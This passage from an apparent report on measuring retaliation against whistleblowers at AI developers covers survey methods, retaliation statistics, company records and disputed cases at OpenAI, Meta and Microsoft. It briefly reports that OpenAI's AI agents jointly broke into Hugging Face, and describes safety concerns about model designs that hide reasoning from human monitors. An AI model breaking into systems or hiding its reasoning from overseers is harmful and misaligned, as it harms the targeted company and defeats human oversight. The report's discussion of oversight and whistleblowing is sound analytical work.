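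The questions also have to be simpler than in an ordinary survey. Researchers cannot ask everyone recorded as "yes" what happened next, because many of them answered "no". In Bangladesh, Boudreau and colleagues could ask only workers in the groups that got direct questions whether they had used an internal channel. A developer would have to combine the steps into one question, such as "In the past year, did you notice a serious safety problem and not tell anyone who could act on it?"

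Repeating the survey can undo the protection. If the software makes a new random choice in each round, an employee who always answers "no" has a 0.8% chance of being recorded as "yes" three times in a row (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Someone who could link the records, and who expected 10% of staff to have a problem to report, could be 93% sure that a person with three "yes" records had one. The survey operator should destroy any link between rounds, or keep each person's form the same, marked or unmarked, in every round.

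Technically skilled staff are likely to notice such flaws, and they can also check whether the software works as promised by submitting 100 test answers of "no" before the survey opens. About 20 should be recorded as "yes", and a result outside 12 to 28 would be suspicious. This is safer than publishing the list of marked forms afterwards, which would expose everyone whose unmarked form recorded a "yes". It is also safer than letting each person watch the randomisation on her own computer, because she could restart the form until it left her "no" unchanged.

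Staff cannot tell from test answers whether the survey software also keeps a secret copy of the real answers. To find out, they or an expert they trust would have to inspect the code and confirm that the server runs the same version, which is easier if an outside body hosts the survey.

Cryptography can deal with the separate problem of personalised links. *ANONIZE*, by Hohenberger, Myers and colleagues, describes a system in which an organiser selects people by email address and each can answer only once, without revealing who they are. A developer could use it to invite everyone on its staff list. A comment or a combination of background answers could still identify someone in a small team, so the system would work best with hard garbling and few background questions.

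A developer could also measure whether its staff are afraid to answer honestly, by asking a random half of them the direct question and the other half the garbled one. The difference between the two estimates shows roughly how much the direct question misses. If 10% of staff had kept quiet about a problem and half of those would hide that when asked directly, the expected difference would be 5 percentage points. With 500 people in each half, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.7 points, so the result could easily be due to chance. With 1,500 in each half, it would be about 1.6 points, small enough to detect the difference in most cases.

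## Follow-up studies of what happens to reporters

Even honest survey respondents can report only what they have noticed. The engineer who found the copied score may know that her rating fell, but not whether it would have fallen anyway or what her manager later told a company that wanted to hire her. To learn whether reporting harms people, researchers have to follow reporters for a year or more and estimate how they would have fared if they had kept quiet. They usually do this by comparing reporters with colleagues in similar jobs who raised no concern.

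### Asking reporters, reading claims and following records

Only reporters can describe most of the quieter forms of retaliation. *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (Brown, 2008) lists intimidation, harassment, heavy scrutiny of work, ostracism, and unsafe or humiliating tasks as the most likely harms. Few of these would appear in a personnel file, and very few could support a criminal charge.

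Rates based on reporters' own accounts depend heavily on the question asked. According to IBAC, Victoria's anti-corruption commission, reporters in the public-sector part of a later Australian study said managers or colleagues had treated them badly in 41% of cases and described some negative repercussion in 81%. The second figure presumably includes people who suffered stress although everyone behaved properly.

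Legal claims contain more detail, such as dates, documents and the employer's reply. But people sue only if they know their rights, can afford it and think they can prove what happened. Someone who stops getting meeting invitations, or whose former manager gives a bad reference over the phone, rarely has proof. Confidential settlements also hide some of the strongest cases.

Employees of the US Department of Veterans Affairs can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency. GAO's *VA Whistleblowers* (2023) reports that 69% of their cases there from fiscal year 2018 to 2022 included a claim of whistleblower retaliation, and that less than 1% of those closed with a settlement. Orange County Coast, a regional news site, reports from GAO's work that about 5% closed in the whistleblower's favour and that most failed for insufficient evidence. The 69% is not a rate of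 retaliation, because people go to the Office when they have a grievance, and the claims that failed were not necessarily false.

An employer's records of pay, ratings, promotions, transfers and departures cover everyone, including people who would never complain, so an evaluator can compare reporters with their colleagues. However, the records end on a person's last day, so they miss bad references and months without work. They can also miss harm to people who stay. Six Veterans Affairs whistleblowers told GAO that managers had retaliated in ways nobody could trace, such as denying them computer equipment they needed or isolating them from colleagues. An evaluator should therefore interview some reporters before deciding which records to collect.

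### Rates and predictors in whole workforces

The Australian research project "Whistling While They Work", led by A. J. Brown, provides some of the best evidence because it surveyed ordinary employees and then identified those who had raised a concern. The first study covered 7,663 officials in 118 public agencies. Among those who had reported a matter of public interest outside their normal duties, 22% said management or colleagues had treated them badly. More named management (18%) than colleagues (9%), and 5% named both. The rate was close to zero in some agencies and as high as 46% in others.

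That survey did not include former employees, but Brown estimates that the true rate would probably not exceed 30% even on very pessimistic assumptions about them.

The second study, *Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019), surveyed 17,778 people in 46 public, private and non-profit organisations in Australia and New Zealand. Of the 5,055 who had raised a concern, 42% felt that management or colleagues had treated them badly. About a quarter of the 5,055 were describing a previous employer, so the study reached some people who had left, but only if they had found work at another participating organisation.

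The researchers also asked managers and staff in roles such as compliance and human resources about cases they had handled or knew of. These respondents said the reporter had been treated badly in 34% of them. They were not necessarily describing the same cases as the reporters, so the gap between 42% and 34% does not measure how much reporters exaggerate. But because the people running the system also see bad treatment in a third of cases, it is hard to attribute the problem to resentment alone.

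The rise from 22% to 42% does not show that treatment got worse, because the second study also counted people with purely personal grievances and people whose job required them to report. IBAC concluded that the rate in the public sector had changed little over the decade. Brown warns that the 46 organisations were probably unrepresentative, since most already seemed strongly committed to handling concerns well. Rates elsewhere could be higher.

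*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005), a meta-analysis, combined 193 correlations from earlier studies, covering 26 samples and 18,781 people. It suggests that features of the workplace may be the best predictors of retaliation, better than the reporter's character. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more closely related to whether people said they would report than to whether they did, which is another reason to distrust hypothetical survey questions.

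In the second Australian study, bad treatment by management was most strongly linked to the seniority of the alleged wrongdoers. On a scale from 1 (very badly) to 5 (very well), reporters rated their treatment by management at about 3.3 on average when the wrongdoer was an ordinary employee and 2.2 when it was a senior manager. Treatment also varied with the extent of confidentiality and with whether the concern mixed a public danger with a personal grievance. In the mixed cases that managers and governance staff described, 54% of reporters were treated badly. Together, the measured factors accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how management treated reporters, so they can't reliably predict what will happen to a particular reporter.

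An AI developer should therefore expect the highest risk when an engineer objects to a release that senior leaders want, especially if she is also disputing her pay. Handling the two issues separately would make it harder to dismiss the safety concern as part of the pay dispute.

Assessing the risk of retaliation as soon as someone raises a concern may help. Reporters who knew of such an assessment rated their treatment by management at 3.8 on average, compared with 2.5 where there was none. Where the risk was assessed only after trouble had begun, the average was only slightly higher, at 2.8. These figures don't prove that the assessments work, because well-run organisations probably do them more often and treat people better anyway. The practice is also rarer than official procedures suggest. All 36 organisations that answered the question said they assessed the risk, but only 8% of reporters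 knew of any assessment in their case.

### Why support groups and famous cases show worse outcomes

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. An earlier version of the paper reported that employees detected 19% of the frauds and the media 14%. In 82% of the cases with an identified employee, that person "alleged" that they were dismissed, left under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered, according to a passage quoted by the consulting firm Fulcrum Inquiry (2007).

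*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) points out that the 82% comes from only 17 employees. That is 14 of the 17, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 96%. Dey and colleagues studied a much larger group who had sued under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private individuals sue companies for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. Of the 897 employees who had first reported internally, about 80% alleged retaliation, including 37% who said the company had fired them.

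| Study | People covered | What counts as harm | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, 2008 | Current Australian public officials who reported a public-interest matter outside their normal duties | Bad treatment by management or colleagues | 22% |
| Brown, 2019 | Reporters found through surveys of 46 organisations | Bad treatment by management or colleagues | 42% |
| Dey and colleagues | Employees who reported internally and later sued | Retaliation alleged in the lawsuit | About 80% |
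| Dyck and colleagues | Identified employees who exposed large corporate frauds | Alleged dismissal, forced departure or altered responsibilities | 82% |

Much of this difference can come from how people enter a sample. Suppose 1,000 people raise concerns and 220 of them suffer for it, as in the first Australian study. If 20% of those 220 contact a support group, but only 1% of the other 780 do, the group will hear from about 44 people who suffered and eight who did not. A survey of its members would find a retaliation rate of 85%, even though the rate among all reporters is 22%.

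Famous cases come from a similarly narrow group. In the first Australian study, 97% of public-interest whistleblowers reported internally first, and fewer than 1% went to the media, typically as a last resort. Management was more likely to treat people badly when their cases went outside the organisation, although the bad treatment may have led them to go outside.

Campaign groups also attract people who share their aims. WhistleblowersUK's *WBAW 23 The Data* describes 103 completed surveys from whistleblowers who attended the group's events in Westminster. All 103 supported repealing Britain's whistleblower law and creating an Office of the Whistleblower. The surveys are useful evidence of these people's views of the law, but a random sample of reporters would be unlikely to agree so completely.

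Workforce surveys err in the other direction when they leave out former staff. They also reveal little about long-term harm, which researchers can study better by seeking out people who have suffered it. Kenny and Fotaki (2021) argue in *The costs and labour of whistleblowing* that the material effects of disclosure are poorly understood, partly because there is little detailed evidence on what speaking out costs people. The project they led from 2016 to 2019 examined financial, personal and career harm. Whistleblowers often lack financial support and have little prospect of finding work in their chosen field, according to the University of Galway's *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*. A follow-up study should therefore ask about legal fees, months without pay and whether the person still works in the same field. A sample of people who have struggled can show which questions to ask, but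 not what share of reporters will struggle.

### Comparing reporters' careers with those of colleagues

GAO's *Department of Veterans Affairs* (2018) compared 129 employees who had reported misconduct to the Office of Special Counsel under their own names between 2010 and 2014 with the rest of the department's staff. It counted "adverse actions", such as dismissal, demotion or a suspension of more than 14 days.

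| Group | Adverse action in the year before | In the year of the report | In the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named whistleblowers | 2% | 10% | 8% |
| Rest of the department | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The share of whistleblowers who faced discipline rose by eight percentage points after they reported, from about three people to 13, while the rate for everyone else stayed the same. This change is more informative than GAO's summary that whistleblowers were 10 times more likely than their peers to face discipline within a year of reporting, because they were already twice as likely to face it beforehand.

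Of the whistleblowers, 66% were missing from the next year's staff list, compared with 9% of other employees. GAO did not establish why they left or why managers disciplined them. Some may have reported to an outside agency because they had already decided to leave. The comparison group also included all other employees, regardless of job or age.

Dey and colleagues used closer matches, forming 86 pairs of a whistleblower and someone from the same company who had held a similar position and was of similar age and, where possible, the same gender. After reporting, the whistleblowers lived in neighbourhoods where the median income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower than would otherwise be expected, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The researchers used neighbourhood income because they could not see what people earned. Someone who took a large pay cut but kept the same house would show little change, so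 the method may miss real losses.

The researchers also traced 89 whistleblowers through a professional networking site. On average, they spent 1.1 years between jobs, but 52% then found a job at least as good as the one they had lost. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to maintain a profile, which would make these results too optimistic.

Dey and colleagues calculated that the average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to offset much of the income loss. But fewer than one in five lawsuits led to a settlement, so most whistleblowers received no settlement money. An engineer whose safety concern involves no fraud against the government cannot claim such a reward.

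### One company's numbers for one year

Suppose 25 people raise concerns at a developer in one year, and six of them (24%) leave within the following 12 months. The company compares them with 100 colleagues who have similar jobs, seniority, length of service and previous ratings, and finds that 12 of those colleagues (12%) leave in the same period. Reporters are therefore twice as likely to leave.

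The standard error of the difference is about 9 percentage points:

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 25 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 100) ≈ 0.091

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 12 ± 18 points, which runs from about −6 to +30. The results are compatible with reporters leaving slightly less often than their colleagues, and also with them leaving much more often, which would be a very serious problem. The company could not honestly say either that it had found retaliation or that there was none.

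A larger comparison group would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 25 reporters. With 1,000 colleagues instead of 100, the interval would still run from about −5 to +29.

Pooling more reporters narrows the interval much more. If five years or five companies produced the same rates, there would be 30 departures among 125 reporters and 60 among 500 colleagues, and the interval would be +4 to +20 percentage points. A developer with six safety reports a year would need about two decades to reach 125, and by then the managers involved would have left. To get there sooner, several developers would have to give their records to an outside body, using the same definitions of "reporter" and "departure". As with a pooled staff survey, the result would not show which company was worst.

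Another remedy is to measure something that varies for everyone, such as performance ratings. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.8, a comparison of 25 reporters with 100 colleagues would have a margin of error of about 0.35 points. The company would detect a true drop of half a point in reporters' ratings, relative to their colleagues', about four times in five. But people who leave get no later rating, so the reporters' average could rise because the worst-treated had left. The company should therefore publish departures alongside ratings.

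The company should match reporters with colleagues who had similar ratings and pay before the concern was raised, because later ratings and pay may already reflect retaliation. It should also choose some colleagues from outside the reporter's team. If they all came from that team and a manager had punished the whole team for an audit, the reporter would look no worse off than the others, and the comparison would miss the retaliation.

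### Whether the report caused the harm

A reporter may already have been in conflict with her manager before she raised a concern. Officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that employees with a history of poor performance or conduct might be more likely to file disclosures, which could explain some of the gap. An employee who expects to be fired might also raise a concern hoping for legal protection. The concern could still be correct, but it would not have caused the dismissal.

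The Australian evidence makes this an unlikely explanation for most bad treatment. In the second study, managers and governance staff said whether each reporter had an existing dispute, such as a disciplinary process or a conflict with a manager. Once the researchers accounted for other factors, none of these disputes had a statistically significant link with bad treatment by management, but existing conflict with colleagues did predict bad treatment by colleagues.

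People who report concerns also leave for reasons other than retaliation. An engineer who learns that her company released a model without testing it may resign because she no longer wants to work there, even if everyone treated her well. Her resignation reflects a failure the board should know about, even though no one retaliated against her. An exit interview by someone outside the company could help distinguish such resignations from those caused by retaliation, although people who want a good reference may give tactful answers.

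Even a precise comparison cannot identify the individuals who suffered retaliation. In the example, six of the 25 reporters left, and about three would have left anyway at their colleagues' rate of 12%. Even if retaliation caused all the extra departures, the figures would not show which three of the six they were. The US nuclear regulator's inspector general had the same difficulty with lowered performance ratings.

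A company with few reporters should therefore have someone outside the manager's chain of command review every adverse decision about a reporter for at least two years. These decisions include low ratings, refused promotions, unwanted transfers and dismissals. The reviewer should check whether the criticism began before the concern, whether the decision-maker knew about the concern, and how the same manager treated other people with similar faults. The last check matters because a manager can punish a reporter for a real mistake that he would have overlooked in anyone else.

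To reduce bias, the company could give the reviewer a mix of files on reporters and their colleagues, with any mention of a concern removed, and ask whether each decision was reasonable. If the reviewer rejected far more of the decisions about reporters than about colleagues, the company would have good reason to investigate. In a small team the reviewer might recognise people, so an outsider would be better. Where possible, the review should happen before decisions take effect, since it is easier to stop an unfair dismissal than to reverse one.

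### Measures that AI developers need

Studies that track only salaries would miss much of what an employee of an AI developer can lose. Many hold unvested equity, shares that become theirs only if they stay until a certain date. Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year and has $900,000 in shares that will vest over the next three years. If the company fires her and she finds a job at the same salary three months later, she loses $75,000 in pay but up to $900,000 in shares. Her new employer may offset some of the lost equity with its own shares.

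The company should record the value of each reporter's unvested shares on the day she raised the concern, then compare her later forfeitures and new grants with those of matched colleagues. If the company is private, it should also check whether reporters got the same opportunities to sell shares. Equity can also affect when reporters leave, because someone with a lot to lose may put up with bad treatment until the next vesting date. Follow-up that ends after a year could miss her departure.

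Non-disparagement terms hide outcomes from anyone outside the company, and people who left after a dispute may be the most likely to have signed them. A developer should record how many departing reporters signed such terms, how much money depended on signing, and whether other departing employees got the same offer.

The third difficulty is the small labour market. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and a manager at one can damage someone's prospects at another with a casual remark that nobody records. An outside body could compare reporters who left with other people who left similar jobs, not with those who stayed. It could ask how long they took to find work, whether they still work on AI safety, and whether an offer fell through after a company contacted their former employer. The time taken to find work could miss the harm on its own, because engineers are in strong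 demand and someone shut out of safety research might quickly find a well-paid job writing other software.

For reporters who stay, a developer can use its internal systems to detect some of the exclusion that doesn't appear in personnel records. It could compare a reporter's computing allowance, access to models and invitations to planning meetings in the six months before and after she raised the concern, and do the same for her matched colleagues. A change might have an innocent explanation, such as the end of a project. The developer should get the reporter's consent first, since someone who has just raised a concern could easily mistake this monitoring for surveillance.

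## Disputed cases at AI developers

Comparing reporters with their colleagues can show that reporters leave more often, but not which of them suffered retaliation. An individual case can sometimes show how a particular person was pressured or which step in a procedure was missing, though it can't show how often either happens. For each case, an evaluator should ask what the person raised and with whom, how the developer responded, what happened to the person, what each side says, and how much of this is confirmed by documents.

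### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped organise the "Right to Warn" letter, declined to sign when he left and afterwards said so publicly. AIWI puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. It also cites a LessWrong forum post claiming that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees for life.

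Within days of the first press reports, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their non-disparagement terms, except where the company had agreed not to disparage them in return, and said it would drop the terms from its standard exit papers. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

If he was right, a count of employees who had lost equity would have been zero the whole time the agreements were in use. As in the model of a manager who threatens his team, an effective threat does not need to be carried out. A developer that reports no forfeitures should therefore also report how many departing employees it asked to sign such terms.

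AIWI adds that only five people are publicly confirmed as released from their contracts. The other 495 or more may also have been released, since most people have no reason to announce it. But outsiders can't tell how many received the message, or trusted it. An evaluator could compare the list of people who signed with the dated release letters.

This case supports a broader conclusion than most because the agreement was a standard form that OpenAI asked many employees to sign. A single dismissal shows little about other dismissals. Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements and publicly renounced them in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute.

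### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed this, saying he had shared only a benign brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had earlier sent board members a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak. He said the company told him the memo was why it fired him rather than just warning him. OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

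Other staff shared his worry about security. Before the end of 2022, some had already told OpenAI's leaders and board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain its technology fairly easily, according to five people cited in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. The other staff's warnings make it more likely that his was reasonable, but they do not show why he lost his job.

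The document he shared would be the best evidence on the alleged leak, because an independent reader could check whether it contained anything secret. The claim about the memo would need different evidence, such as notes from the dismissal meeting or how the company treated someone who had shared a similar document but never written to the board.

### The dismissals of 1 October 2026

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed them on 1 October 2026. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

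The three had raised several related concerns. Current AI models write out much of their reasoning on an internal scratchpad, which people can read to see why a model did something. Newer designs might reason for longer while writing down less. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree not to pursue designs that hide the scratchpad from people. Balesni shared the proposal with colleagues and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

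In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI agreed to an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Wang thought AI development was moving too fast and had signed a public letter calling for an international slowdown.

Most of these concerns went through ordinary working discussions, the preferred route under OpenAI's policy. Compliance's log may therefore have no entry for any of the three, and an evaluator who searched it for reporters who later lost their jobs might miss them.

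OpenAI responded to some of what they said. It allowed METR a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team working with METR. After the dismissals, OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed that keeping models open to monitoring "requires an industrywide commitment, including from OpenAI". Agreeing is easier than giving up a profitable design, however, and neither side has said what OpenAI decided about the designs.

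The leak investigation began after the news site The Information claimed on 1 September that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was looking for the source. Its security investigators called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face inquiry. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

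Each of them says they were given a different reason, according to the Hindustan Times and *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR published by KJZZ.

| Person | Reason the person says OpenAI gave | The person's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared company secrets, and had permission to discuss the August proposal with Greenblatt |
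| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and his use of unapproved channels | He was the technical contact for METR's inquiry, and disappearing messages are basic security practice |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive email by mistake, and reported it at once |

All three say they received no written explanation of what information they had mishandled. They also deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company.

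OpenAI denies punishing the three researchers for their views. It told the Wall Street Journal that an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies for handling sensitive information". It also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. In Wang's case, a spokeswoman said the access to the mailbox was not itself the problem, which leaves unclear what was. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI also gave NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company has alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but has published no details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

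### Weighing the two accounts

The timing offers some support for OpenAI. The investigation followed a published leak, and investigators questioned other employees too, so the company did not open it merely to get rid of these three. OpenAI also had good reason to worry about its secrets. In a separate case, US prosecutors announced charges on 13 October against another OpenAI engineer for hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. If OpenAI's leaders really agreed with the researchers about monitoring, they also had less reason to punish them for expressing that view.

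OpenAI has not publicly identified any document, recipient or date, which supports the researchers. A company may need to withhold such details from the public to protect its technology and former employees' privacy. But neither reason prevents OpenAI from telling the three researchers, and Balesni has invited it to write to them directly. OpenAI's lawyers may, however, have advised against putting anything in writing that could be used in court.

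If the three are right that no written reasons were given, that is a gap in procedure, whichever account is correct. An employee can't contest a finding she hasn't seen. Colleagues who also talk to outside evaluators can't tell which behaviour to avoid, so their safest course is to stop talking to evaluators altogether.

The resemblance to Aschenbrenner's case is weak evidence of a pattern. In both cases, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers who had criticised it internally, and said they had mishandled information. OpenAI could be using leak investigations against critics. But the people who worry most about safety are probably also the most likely to consult outside researchers, so even an honest investigation could be more likely to implicate them.

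OpenAI could also have found a real breach and punished it more severely because of who committed it. If the three are covered employees under SB 53, they could sue over such mixed motives, and the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI once they showed that a protected report contributed to the punishment.

Who received the concerns could matter a great deal in such a case. SB 53 does not list METR or Greenblatt as recipients, so conversations with them would probably not count as protected reports. Balesni's discussions with a board member and an executive might count, but a general argument about where model design is heading may not describe a specific enough danger. None of the three appears to have sued so far.

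### Records that would help to decide

| Record | Would support OpenAI if | Would support the researchers if |
|---|---|---|
| Written findings of the investigation | They date from before 1 October and name the information, the rule and the recipient | They are vague, or someone wrote them after the dismissals |
| Rules and permissions for contact with evaluators | The rules clearly banned the channels used, and staff knew it | Managers had approved the contacts, or used Signal for similar work |
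| Comparable breaches | Staff who had raised no concerns lost their jobs for the same conduct | Such staff got a warning or nothing |
| Timing and origin of the investigation | Access logs or the leaked details pointed to the three | Investigators chose them for their views or their links to METR |
| Who made the decision | People with no stake in the disputes over design and access | The managers whom the three had opposed |
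| Wang's requests to the IT department and the mailbox log | She never asked for removal, or opened many emails | She asked a year earlier and opened one email, which she reported |

Comparable breaches would probably be the most informative of these, because they are the only direct evidence of how OpenAI treats the same conduct by people who have not criticised it. A comparison could start with the other employees investigators questioned in September. If some of them had used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI should be able to explain the difference. The comparison would involve few people, and possibly none of them did quite the same thing.

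OpenAI could not publish most of these records without exposing model designs or private messages, so an independent reviewer would have to read them. The board could appoint someone who does no other work for the company and reports to directors who had no part in the decision. The reviewer would need to interview the three as well as the investigators, and should publish a conclusion and a list of anything OpenAI withheld. A review based only on the security team's final summary would add very little.

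### After the dismissals

The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that they feared the way OpenAI had handled and communicated the dismissals had weakened a culture of open disagreement about safety among their former colleagues, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns.

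This evidence is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with the company. But a chilling effect depends on what employees believe, so it could be real even if every dismissal was justified. OpenAI could check for one by asking staff the same protected survey question at intervals, or by counting how many employees agree to speak to evaluators each month. A low number now would be hard to interpret without an earlier figure for comparison.

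Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the terms still fall short of Altman's September pledge to give such assessors the same access as employees. The agreements are little evidence of why OpenAI dismissed the three, since a company can welcome outside assessors and still punish an employee for talking to them in the wrong way.

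California sued OpenAI on the same day over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack resulted from an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The state's allegations are so far unproven. If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to obtain internal messages about how managers answered staff who warned them, which none of the voluntary sources would provide.

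### Meta's non-disparagement agreement

Sarah Wynn-Williams, once director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta), published a memoir critical of the company years after she left. Under her exit agreement and the arbitration ruling mentioned in the section on scoring, ten critical remarks could cost her $500,000.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's defence is that she signed voluntarily, while Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, has accused the company of trying to "silence and punish" her. The ruling and the penalty are the best-established facts in the case, but they concern a contract, so they do not show whether the memoir is accurate or whether Meta handled her concerns badly while she worked there.

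The case is also not about AI safety, but it shows anyone at Meta who is thinking of criticising an AI model after leaving that the company will enforce such a promise. However, the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects employees' right to act together, has found some of Meta's non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses unlawful. Two employees who signed different versions could therefore have very different rights, and would probably need a lawyer to find out what theirs are.

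### Concerns that led to a change

Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee, warned the company that Copilot Designer, its AI image generator, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. He later took his concerns to the US Federal Trade Commission and the Senate. Microsoft kept the product on the market but updated some of its safety features. Jones still worked at Microsoft when AIWI last updated its summary, in March 2026.

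Compared with other published cases, this one went well, since the product changed and he kept his job. But Microsoft made the changes after he had gone to the authorities and the public, so the case does not show that the internal report would have been enough. Microsoft's records could help settle that question if they include the dates when engineers started work on each fix.

In August 2026, a senior OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one of NDTV's sources. Staff had been asking for better security for almost four years. The Hugging Face attack a month earlier is a more likely trigger than the staff warnings, though these may have helped managers see what needed fixing.

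### AIWI's collection of cases

AIWI has collected more than 70 whistleblowing cases from AI and technology companies and published 22 of them, chosen because they concern AI safety or frontier developers. Six involve named people, including Kokotajlo and Jones, and 16 rest on anonymous sources. AIWI used public material and invited the whistleblowers to review their own cases, but it did not contact the companies, so the collection is a good guide to what the whistleblowers say happened but gives little indication of how their employers would respond.

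Most of the six people in the named cases raised their concerns internally first. Three later founded organisations, while Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed.

AIWI also states that all the named cases had an impact on the company. This claim is weaker than it sounds because AIWI counts greater public or regulatory scrutiny as an impact, and a case that attracted no attention was unlikely to enter the collection.

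The 16 anonymous cases are more loosely related. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes a leaked Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document and then revised it. But *Anonymous Sources* also includes delays to a data-centre project and the departure of half of xAI's founders, and some of the sources were government officials. Most of the summaries don't mention anyone trying to use an internal channel. An exception is xAI, where safety teams reportedly warned management repeatedly that the company's tools could produce child sexual abuse material.

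AIWI points out that these 16 cases, from a single year, outnumber the named cases from almost a decade. Anonymous reporting may well be growing, but the two counts are not directly comparable, because AIWI counts news stories for the anonymous cases and mostly individual people for the named ones. AIWI's company totals also don't match its case descriptions. It attributes six of the 16 cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but describes seven involving OpenAI and six involving xAI.

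Even a complete collection of public cases would leave out concerns that a company resolved quietly. Suppose staff at each of two developers raise 50 concerns. Managers at the first deal properly with 40 and ignore ten, while managers at the second deal properly with ten and ignore 40. If staff at each company take two of the ignored concerns to the press, outsiders see two cases at each, although the first company handled 80% of its concerns well and the second only 20%.

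## Test reports, interviews and inspections by outsiders

Outsiders with some access to a company can learn things that never reach the press about how it handles staff concerns. They might send test reports through the company's own channels, interview staff and read files, or work inside the company for months.

### What happened when a researcher used the hotlines

The most direct way to test a hotline is to use it. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, asked nearly 250 large US companies four questions about possible misconduct. He found that a fifth of them had some obstacle to reporting and about 10% did not respond in time.

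An earlier version, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), describes the method in detail. Soltes drew 250 companies at random from 685 in two stock-market indexes. In one of the four questions, a city council member wanted to borrow a company car park for an event at his child's school, and the person asking knew that the council also decided on zoning. In another, a supervisor had suggested holding back invoices to balance the budget. The other two concerned a colleague photographed at a neo-Nazi rally and an employee who did not drink for religious reasons and feared losing clients to colleagues who did.

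Soltes sent the questions through web forms, or by email where a company had no form, and checked for a reply about two weeks later. He had planned to ask them by telephone as well, but what the operators wrote down varied too much. On one line he was cut off twice, both times at about the point when the operator was finding the PIN he would need to follow up his report. He therefore tested the telephone lines only by asking whether the person who answered could take a report.

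| Obstacle | Times found |
|---|---|
| Web link to a hotline vendor's general page instead of the company's own | 20 |
| Web form that nobody could complete properly, for instance because the company's locations were missing | 13 |
| Other web faults, such as error messages and pages that loaded only at times | 10 |
| Email that bounced | 4 |
| "Anonymous" email address that accepted only messages from company accounts | 1 |
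| Telephone faults, such as disconnected or wrong numbers | 5 |

These 53 obstacles occurred at 49 companies, or 21% of the 231 that Soltes could test. At one company, the employee who answered told him he had the wrong number. She then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take his report, which was supposed to be anonymous.

Soltes suspects that companies set up working channels and then fail to maintain them. Companies that he predicted would have weak financial controls were less likely to have a faulty channel, which gives this some support. But their codes of conduct were more likely to discourage anonymous reports, which looks more deliberate.

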